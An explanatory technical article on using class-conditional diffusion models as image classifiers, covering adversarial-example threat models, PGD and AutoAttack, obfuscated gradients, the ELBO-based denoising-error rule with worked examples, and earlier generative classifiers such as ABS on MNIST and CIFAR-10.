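# Diffusion models as image classifiers and their robustness to adversarial examples

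## What are adversarial examples, and what does a diffusion model learn?

A diffusion classifier is an image classifier built on a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If it has learned to do this for each of several classes (cats, ships, trucks), it can also be used to classify new images. The classifier adds noise to an image, has the model remove the noise once under each class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. Much of the interest in these classifiers comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Ordinary classifiers fail on such images very often, and several groups have tested whether diffusion classifiers do better. Judging those tests requires knowing how researchers attack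 a classifier and what a diffusion model learns in training.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to an original image x but that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one. The attacker may aim for a particular wrong class (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong class (an untargeted attack). Every classifier fails if the attacker can change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows.

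The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning they know the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of any defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) call this the hardest setting for a defender. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals. Athalye and colleagues also object to limiting the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, and succeeds equally often, the second defence is no more robust.

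Most experiments limit the attacker's changes using one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard ℓ∞ threat model allows each value to change by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its standard limit is 0.5. Both limits are customary for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each threat model allows some changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ model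 allows.

Both distances can be large even when people barely notice the change. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, though a person sees the same picture. The paper's attack, StAdv, moves pixels instead of adding to their values. It gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement and reads the colour from the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels. An optimiser chooses displacements that push the classifier towards a wrong class, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently, so that the picture bends smoothly. Against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks with 93.16% and 95.82% accuracy on normal test images, StAdv succeeded 99.56% and 98.84% of the time. Later work uses it to test whether a defence copes with a kind of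 change outside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The standard way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, the attack runs as follows.

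1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has strayed beyond the permitted distance or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times or more.

In symbols, x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))), where L is the loss, y the true class and Proj the clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

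A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right after an attack. This is an upper estimate, because an image that PGD fails on counts as correct even if a better search would have succeeded.

How large the error can be became clear from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They noticed that when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

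- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are all larger or smaller by a common factor, run against nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help.

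An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy search but 0% against the search with the other loss, on the same images and under the same 8/255 limit.

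AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness in 2026, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. But it runs a fixed set of attacks, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. It can be weaker than plain PGD with averaged gradients against defences that use randomness, as Lee and Kim found for methods that clean images with a diffusion model before classifying them.

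### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it is learning, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two layers,

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the perturbed images take the place of the originals. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy against PGD. Croce and Hein later measured one of the group's models at 44.04%, against a reported 47.04%, which is a small loss by the standards of that study. Athalye and colleagues likewise failed to lower the claims for this method.

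Adversarial training has two known drawbacks. It lowers accuracy on normal images, and a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations gains limited protection against other kinds of changes. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares under the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 27% to 64% and accuracy on unaltered images from 82% to 94%, while its ordinary reference model classifies 99.44% of unaltered images correctly. How well adversarial training works also depends on the attack used during training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that several defences did worse combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone, because the attack used for training was too weak to find the examples that mattered.

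### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow gradients, so a defence can look strong just by making gradients unreliable. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as repeatedly feeding a network's output back into it. Nine defences at a 2018 machine-learning conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

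Two of their tools recur throughout the later literature. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. One defence, for example, turned each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, and substituting a simple ramp for that encoding on the backward pass cut the model's accuracy from 50% to 0% at a limit of 0.031. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws:

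∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇f_{r1}(x) + … + ∇f_{rn}(x)),

where each r is one draw. Another defence resized and padded the image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible; EOT took its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The third kind of obfuscation often yields to BPDA too. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

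Five symptoms can indicate obfuscated gradients. A single gradient step may work better than many, an attack without gradients may work better than one with them, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. The attack's success rate may also stay flat as the permitted distance grows, or stay below 100% when the distance is unlimited. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can show none of these symptoms and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, although researchers have come to treat their absence as evidence that it does not.

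A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. In practice, even these attacks often miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their own designers had evaluated with adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For any new kind of classifier, the effort put into the attack therefore matters as much as the resulting robust accuracy.

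### What a diffusion model learns

Training starts from real images and ruins them. For an image x and a noise level σ, one draws a value ε for every pixel from the standard normal distribution and forms

x_t = x + σε.

The index t tracks how far the noising has gone, and σ grows with it. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses σ from 0.002 to 80 for data with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the weakest noise is invisible and the strongest hides the image. Many papers also shrink the image as they add noise, writing x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t ε. This is equivalent to the simpler form, because dividing by √α_t gives the unshrunk image plus noise at level σ_t/√α_t (*GEPC*, 2026).

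A network D, the denoiser, takes x_t and σ and estimates x. Training lowers the squared error ‖D(x_t; σ) − x‖², averaged over images and noise draws. Some models estimate the noise ε instead. This is equivalent because subtracting the estimated image from x_t and dividing by σ gives an estimate of ε, whose squared error is the image estimate's squared error divided by σ². To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly at decreasing noise levels.

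No denoiser can recover x exactly, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy image x_t. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average of those clean images, weighted by their probability given x_t, which is written E[x | x_t]. At high noise, this average approaches the mean of the whole dataset, which looks like a blur.

This average determines the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. If p_σ is the probability density of images after noise of level σ, the optimal denoiser satisfies

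∇ log p_σ(x_t) = (D(x_t; σ) − x_t) / σ².

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives a short proof. The density p_σ is a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each clean image x. The gradient of each curve at x_t is its height there times (x − x_t)/σ². Adding these gradients over all clean images and dividing by p_σ(x_t) gives the gradient of log p_σ at x_t. By Bayes' theorem, each curve's height divided by p_σ(x_t) is the probability of x given x_t, so the sum equals (E[x | x_t] − x_t)/σ². This result is called Tweedie's formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes denoising as one step uphill on the log-density of noisy images, with step size σ².

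A dataset of one-pixel images illustrates the formula. Each pixel is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the optimal denoiser is tanh(x_t/σ²). At σ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.5 almost certainly came from +1. The denoiser returns 0.96, and the score is about +1.9, which points strongly towards +1. At σ = 1, the same value could easily have come from either −1 or +1. The denoiser returns 0.46, and the score is about −0.04, which points weakly towards 0. The score therefore depends on the noise level, because it describes the distribution of images blurred by that much noise rather than that of the clean images.

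The identity is also exact only for the optimal denoiser. A trained network approximates that denoiser, and training measures its error only on real images with added noise. Lu notes that the score can be complicated at low noise, where it reflects the fine structure of the data.

For classification, the model also needs information about classes. In class-conditional training, the network receives the label y as an extra input, and noise is added only to the image (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Diffusion Models*). The same argument then gives a separate score for each class, ∇ log p_σ(x_t | y), which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable as an image of that class, such as a cat or a truck.

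### Two ways to classify

Most image classifiers are discriminative. They take an image x and output p(y | x), the probability of each class given the image, and training adjusts them until those probabilities fit the labels. At no point do they estimate how probable the image itself is. A generative classifier works in the other direction. It models p(x | y), how likely the image is among images of class y, and then applies Bayes' theorem:

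p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

with the sum running over all classes y′. If the classes are equally common, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, assume, p(y) cancels and the classifier picks the class that makes the image most likely. For unequal classes one adds log p(y) to each class's score before comparing.

The two routes would give the same result if both models were perfect, since Bayes' theorem is an identity. During training, however, a discriminative network can use any feature that separates cats from trucks and ignore the rest of the picture, whereas a generative model has to account for all 3,072 numbers, including the background. That is harder, and most of what the generative model has to account for is irrelevant to the label.

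A class-conditional diffusion model seems well suited to generative classification, but its denoiser gives the gradient of log p_σ(x_t | y), while Bayes' theorem requires the value of p(x | y) on the clean image. The denoising error can be used to compute a lower bound on log p(x | y), which serves as a substitute.

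## How does a diffusion model classify an image?

The denoising error depends on which class label the network receives with the image. The network usually restores a noisy photograph of a cat more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "truck", because the right label narrows down what the clean image could be. The derivation below expresses this intuition as a formula and determines how much weight the error at each noise level should get.

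### From Bayes' theorem to denoising errors

For equally common classes, Bayes' theorem reduces to

p(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σ p(x | y′).

The difficulty is p(x | y). A diffusion model generates an image in T denoising steps, from pure noise x_T through x_{T−1} down to x_1 and finally the clean image x. The probability of x is therefore an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to it:

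p(x | y) = ∫ p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) dx_1 … dx_T.

Nobody can compute this integral directly for real images, but it has a lower bound that is easy to estimate. Chen and colleagues derive the bound as follows.

1. Multiply and divide the integrand by q(x_1, …, x_T | x), the probability that adding noise to x produces that particular sequence. The integral is now an average of the ratio p/q over noisy versions of x itself.
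2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log p(x | y) is at least the average of log(p/q). This average is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.
3. Split the ELBO into one term per denoising step. Each term compares two bell curves for the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}. One is computed from the true x and the other from the network's estimate of x. The curves have the same width, so the comparison depends only on the squared distance between their centres, which is proportional to the squared error of the network's estimate.

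The result is

log p(x | y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E‖D(x_t; σ_t, y) − x‖²,

where D is the denoiser with the label y as an extra input and E is the average over noise draws. For noise of the form x_t = x + σ_t ε, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, give the weight as w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³. When the steps are very fine, the sum becomes an integral over σ with weight σ⁻³. An error of a given size therefore counts for far more at low noise than at high noise.

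The constant C covers two leftover terms. The first compares the fully noised image with the pure noise from which generation starts, and does not depend on the class. The second comes from the last denoising step and does depend on the class. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, drop this second term because it is typically small and there are a thousand steps.

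Write L_y for the weighted sum of errors under class y. Putting the bound in place of log p(x | y) in Bayes' theorem gives

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / Σ exp(−L_y′),

because the factor exp(C) appears in every term and cancels. This is a softmax, the function that an ordinary classifier applies to its final scores, with minus the weighted denoising error as the score of each class. To get a decision without probabilities, one picks the class with the smallest L_y. For unequal classes, the correction log p(y) applies to −L_y.

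### When the rule is exact

The formula replaces a likelihood with a lower bound, so its accuracy depends on the gap between the two, written d_y for class y. Chen and colleagues state their theorem for the case where d_y goes to zero for every class, but their proof shows that d_y only needs to be the same for every class. In the exact posterior, each exp(−L_y) is multiplied by exp(d_y). An equal gap makes this factor cancel, just as exp(C) did, so the formula is exact however loose the bound is.

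If the gaps differ, the rule underrates the classes with looser bounds. The true odds between two classes are the rule's odds multiplied by exp(d_y − d_y′). The rule still ranks the two classes correctly if the difference between their gaps is smaller than the difference between their values of L.

An optimal denoiser removes the problem. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) contrasts the ELBO, which is an inequality, with an older identity from information theory that links denoising error and information exactly, and extends that identity to single data points. *ItDPDM* (2025) gives the version for discrete data as

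−log P(x) = ½ ∫ mmse(x, γ) dγ.

Here γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, equal to 1/σ² in the notation above, and mmse(x, γ) is the expected squared error of the optimal denoiser on the image x. Changing the variable from γ to σ turns ½ dγ into σ⁻³ dσ, which is the ELBO weight again. For continuous data the formula needs an extra offset, but it is the same for every class. So comparing the weighted errors gives the exact likelihood ratio if the denoisers are optimal and the noise levels cover a continuous range. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) points out that this doesn't require solving a differential equation, unlike an earlier way of getting likelihoods from diffusion models.

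Even an optimal denoiser does not guarantee a correct label. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) notes that an optimal denoiser given the label cannot do worse on average than one without it, since it could always ignore the label. That average is over many images, so an image of a very unusual cat may still be easier to restore under the label "dog". The classifier would then mislabel it, even if it used the exact likelihoods.

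### A worked example

We can check the rule by hand using two classes of one-pixel images. Pixel values are normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The image to classify is x = 0.4.

For a class with mean m, the optimal denoiser is

D(x_t) = (x_t + σ²m) / (1 + σ²),

a compromise between the noisy value and the class mean that moves towards the mean as the noise grows. Substituting x_t = 0.4 + σε and averaging over ε gives the expected squared error

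(σ² + σ⁴(0.4 − m)²) / (1 + σ²)².

At σ = 1, the error is (1 + 0.36)/4 = 0.34 for the first class and (1 + 1.96)/4 = 0.74 for the second. The label +1 gives the smaller error because 0.4 is closer to +1 than to −1.

To get the likelihood ratio, one needs all noise levels. The second error exceeds the first by 1.6σ⁴/(1 + σ²)². Multiplying by σ⁻³ and integrating over all σ from zero to infinity gives

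∫ 1.6σ / (1 + σ²)² dσ = 0.8.

Comparing the two bell curves directly also gives 0.8, because their log-likelihoods at 0.4 differ by (1.4² − 0.6²)/2. If the two classes are equally common, the posterior probability of the first is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the second class were three times as common as the first, the prior would subtract log 3, or about 1.1, from this difference. The first class's posterior would fall to 0.43, and the classifier would choose the second class instead.

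Each of the two integrals is infinite on its own, because the contribution of the σ² in the numerator of the error formula, weighted by σ⁻³, grows without limit as σ approaches zero. This σ² does not depend on the class, so its contribution cancels when the classes are compared, but only because both are compared over the same noise levels.

By the same formula, noise levels below σ contribute a fraction σ²/(1 + σ²) of the total gap, so half of it comes from σ below 1 and only 1% from σ below 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the expected error is about 0.0098 under the right class and 0.0100 under the wrong one, so an excess of 2% in the network's error under the right class would reverse the comparison at that noise level. At σ = 1 the error under the wrong class is more than twice the error under the right one, so a 2% excess would not change which is lower.

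### The algorithm

For real images the expected errors have no formula, so the classifier estimates them by sampling:

1. Choose a set of noise levels.
2. For each level σ, draw random noise ε and form the noisy image x + σε.
3. Run the denoiser on each noisy image once per candidate class, and record the squared error of its estimate.
4. Multiply each error by the weight for its noise level, and add up or average the results for each class.
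5. If the classes are not equally common, subtract log p(y) from the total for class y.
6. Return the class with the smallest total. If probabilities are needed, apply a softmax to minus the totals.

The classifier runs many evaluations, each a single pass through the network, and never generates a picture. Most implementations use the same noisy images for every class, which reduces random variation in the comparison, so it needs less compute.

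Designs differ most in step 1. Li and colleagues tested one noise level at a time on photographs of cat and dog breeds, using a model with 1,000 levels. Accuracy was highest near level 500. With too little noise, the network can restore the picture whatever the label, and with too much, little of the picture is left. But sampling only around level 500 worked poorly as the number of samples grew, and evenly spaced levels over the whole range did best. Li and colleagues suspect that repeatedly sampling a few levels biases the estimate of the ELBO. Chen and colleagues use every level and found that one noise draw at each is enough, because the sum over levels already averages out most of the randomness.

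The theory requires squared errors in step 3, but Li and colleagues found that adding up absolute errors worked better on about half of their datasets. With a model not trained for the task, absolute errors raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.4% to 88.4%. With a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 75.6%. The group calls the gain puzzling because neither the theory nor the model's training uses absolute errors.

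### How much each noise level should count

The derivation gives the weight σ⁻³, but most diffusion models are trained with other weights because these produce better pictures. A common choice is to weight the squared error of the noise estimate equally at every step. This error is the squared image error divided by σ², so the choice amounts to a weight of σ⁻² on the squared image error. Since σ⁻³ dσ = σ⁻² d(log σ), this matches the likelihood if the steps are evenly spaced in log σ. Common schedules have relatively few steps at the lowest noise levels, so equal weighting gives those levels less influence than they have in the likelihood.

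Weighting the image errors equally over σ is a larger departure. In the example above, the difference between the two errors approaches 1.6 as σ grows, so high noise levels dominate the average. Averaged over σ from 0 to 80, the difference is about 1.55 instead of 0.8, and the first class's posterior rises from 0.69 to 0.83. The decision stays the same in this example because the first class has the smaller error at every noise level.

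When the classes have unequal spread, the decision itself can change. Suppose class A has mean 0 and variance 4, class B has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and x is again 0.4. The likelihood favours B, with a posterior of 0.67, because B concentrates its probability in a narrow range that includes 0.4. But at high noise each denoiser returns its class mean, and 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1. The image error, averaged equally over σ from 0 to 80, is about 0.23 for A and 0.36 for B, so the classifier picks A.

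These calculations assume optimal denoisers, for which σ⁻³ is the right weight, but it can be the worst weight for trained networks. In the paper on certified robustness, Chen and colleagues tried six weights with one CIFAR-10 model, by Karras and colleagues, on 512 test images. They applied the weights to the model's image errors. In the table, σ_d is a constant for the spread of the data.

| Weight on the image error | Accuracy on unaltered images |
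|---|---|
| Full training weight (the next row times 1/σ² + 1/σ_d²) | 94.92% |
| Bell curve in log σ (how often training used each noise level) | 93.75% |
| 1/σ | 90.23% |
| 1/σ² + 1/σ_d² | 88.67% |
| Equal | 85.76% |
| ELBO | 44.53% |

They conclude that the classifier should use the same weights as training. Li and colleagues found something similar with DiT, a class-conditional diffusion model trained on ImageNet. DiT has one output trained with equal weights on noise errors and another trained with the exact variational bound. Classifying by the equally weighted errors gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the bound.

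A third set of results does not fit this explanation. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) compared four weights on Caltech101, a dataset of about a hundred kinds of objects. With Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, the training weight gave 56.1% accuracy and the likelihood weight gave 62.0%. A hand-made weight that falls off as exp(−6t), with t running from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, gave 68.9%, and weights fitted to labelled images gave 70.2%. With Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, all four weights gave between 71.4% and 73.1%.

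Classifying with the training weights is therefore not always best. Clark and Jaini attribute the differences to low noise. Imagen classifies poorly at very low noise levels, and their hand-made weight gives low noise less influence than the training and likelihood weights do. They suspect that Stable Diffusion is less sensitive because it works on a compressed version of the image, while Imagen works on the pixels. The one-pixel example suggests why low noise is risky in general. The errors under different classes are almost equal at low noise, so small flaws in the network can outweigh the information about the class, and the factor σ⁻³ magnifies these flaws.

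A diffusion classifier that works well in practice therefore usually does not compute the likelihood in the derivation. Clark and Jaini note that a steadily changing weight like theirs can still be interpreted as giving a bound on a likelihood, but the likelihood is that of images with some noise already added. Results that assume the exact ELBO weight do not automatically apply to a classifier with another weight.

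The probabilities are even less reliable than the decisions. Li and colleagues average the errors over noise levels, whereas the ELBO sums them, and Chen and colleagues also divide by the number of pixel values. Dividing every error by the same constant does not change which class has the smallest error, but it pushes the softmax towards equal probabilities. If the gap of 0.8 in the example were divided by 1,000, the posterior would be 0.5002. If the classes had unequal priors, the log p(y) term would then outweigh the evidence from the image. Adding it makes sense only when the errors are on the scale of log-likelihoods.

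A constant fitted to labelled images can correct the scale afterwards. Clark and Jaini tried this on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and still found the probabilities poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the classifier was right. The number of network passes needed to rule out all the other classes, which is higher for hard images, was a better guide to confidence.

### Where the method came from

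Generative classifiers are much older than diffusion models, but the rule above was first published in March 2023, in papers by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and by Clark and Jaini at Google DeepMind. Both groups mainly studied how much a text-to-image model learns about the content of images, rather than adversarial examples. They used the model as a zero-shot classifier, which receives no training on the classes it has to tell apart. Because a text-to-image model takes a written description instead of a class label, the classifier turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" and compares the denoising errors under the different sentences.

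Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 with equal weights and evenly spaced noise levels. Clark and Jaini used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen, with randomly chosen noise levels and their hand-made weight. They used only the part of Imagen that generates 64 × 64 pixel pictures. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 × 512 pixel picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four values at each position, and adds and removes noise in that grid. A classifier built on it therefore measures errors in the compressed picture, and any likelihood they approximate is that of the compressed picture, not of the pixels.

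Zero-shot classifiers at the time were usually compared with CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with their captions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first column comes from Li and colleagues and the others from Clark and Jaini, with CLIP at its full input resolution.

| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Imagen | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
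| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 96.6 | 94.7 |
| STL-10 (ten classes of objects) | 95.4 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 87.3 | 72.5 | 66.5 | 89.9 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 77.7 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |

These models differ in size, training data and resolution, so the table doesn't show which kind of training is better. Because the method takes a lot of computation, both groups also tested on subsets, with 2,000 ImageNet images in one paper and 4,096 images per dataset in the other. Accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the choices in the algorithm. Li and colleagues ran their own version with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on Oxford Pets, about 14 and 15 points more than Clark and Jaini got from the same model, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

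Low resolution explains some of the weak results. Stable Diffusion was trained mostly on large images. Clark and Jaini found that its ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying them, and to 15.5% at 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Classifying images by their denoising errors also worked better than the more obvious method of training an ordinary network on generated images. Li and colleagues trained such a network on 10,000 Stable Diffusion images per class, and it reached 18.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.4% for the denoising errors.

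The method fails when the description has little effect on the network's output. Imagen enlarges its small pictures with further diffusion models, which take the small picture as input and can remove noise well with any description. When Clark and Jaini used the first of these models as a classifier, it reached only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Similarly, Stable Diffusion generates nearly the same animal for "Birman" and "Ragdoll", two breeds of cat. Li and colleagues measured 45% accuracy on these two classes, slightly worse than guessing. Further training on 175 pictures of the two breeds, with an added penalty for low error under the wrong name, raised the accuracy to 85%.

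The experiment with DiT is more relevant to work on robustness because it uses class labels and a model trained on the same dataset as the networks it was compared with. Li and colleagues evaluated each class 250 times per image on 10,000 ImageNet images. The diffusion classifier reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, and 81.2% for the best discriminative network they tested. DiT's training varied the images only by random flips, whereas discriminative networks usually need stronger variations to avoid overfitting. The group believed this was the first model trained to learn p(x | y) to come close to strong discriminative networks on ImageNet.

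*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) combined a text-to-image model with a separate network for image features. This raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 61.40% to 71.44% and made classification far faster. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) applied the 2023 rule with equal weights to class-conditional models that they trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues describe the two 2023 papers as concurrent with their own work. They had arrived at the same rule, but their aim was to build a classifier that withstands adversarial attacks.

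## Were earlier generative classifiers robust?

Before diffusion classifiers existed, researchers hoped that generative classifiers would resist adversarial examples. To fool a generative classifier, an attacker has to make an image more likely under a wrong class than under the right one, which one might expect to require changing what the image shows. From 2018 onwards, several groups tested this idea with other kinds of generative model. It held up fairly well on handwritten digits but poorly on photographs.

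### Handwritten digits

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced analysis by synthesis (ABS), a method for classifying MNIST's greyscale digits of 28 × 28 pixels. ABS uses ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. A variational autoencoder turns an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Like a diffusion model, it learns by maximizing an ELBO.

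To classify an image, ABS searches each digit's model for the code that best reproduces the image. It tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Each digit's score is essentially minus the squared distance between the image and the reconstruction, less a penalty for improbable codes. Changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of ε changes its distance to any reconstruction by at most ε, so the scores can only change gradually. From this the group derived a guarantee that altering the decision takes an ℓ2 change of at least 0.69 on average, provided that the search finds the best codes.

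The table gives accuracy in per cent under the most successful of many attacks on each image. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The binary models round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | No attack | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ0 up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Binary ordinary network | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
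| Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

ABS did far better than the other models under the ℓ2 limit but fell to 8% under the ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, which is too far for gradually changing scores to help. Binary ABS reached 77% under the ℓ∞ limit, but rounding alone took the ordinary network from 0% to 64%, so much of the 77% probably comes from the rounding rather than the generative model.

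The search over codes also keeps an attacker from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need no gradients and designed one attack specifically for ABS. The guarantee doesn't depend on any attack, but it covers much smaller changes than the median ℓ2 distance of 2.3 that their attacks needed to fool ABS.

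In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) could compute gradients through their "deep Bayes" classifiers. These also use variational autoencoders, but with a single model for all classes and ten random codes per class instead of the long search. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, PGD reduced the accuracy of the four generative versions to between 5.5% and 30.8%. A variant of PGD with momentum reduced all four to about 9% or less. They were generally harder to fool than comparable discriminative models, but they were not robust at this limit.

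The same group tried a two-class problem, telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, accuracy was between 67% and 84% on images that every model had classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy stayed above 95% under an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, and adversarial examples made for substitute networks were also less effective than PGD. If obfuscated gradients had been protecting the classifiers, these two attacks should have worked better than PGD.

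### Photographs

Telling aeroplanes from frogs is much easier than the full CIFAR-10 task. On all ten classes, the deep Bayes classifiers stayed below 50% accuracy without any attack, and a preliminary version of ABS reached 54%. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reached about 90% by giving the generative classifier features from a discriminative network instead of pixels, and the combination withstood attacks better than the discriminative network alone. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) extends this design and reports over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the paper's attack strength of 0.05. However, the only attacks tested were a single-step method and 30 steps of PGD, and the classifier draws random codes whenever it classifies, so a stronger attack might well lower the figure.

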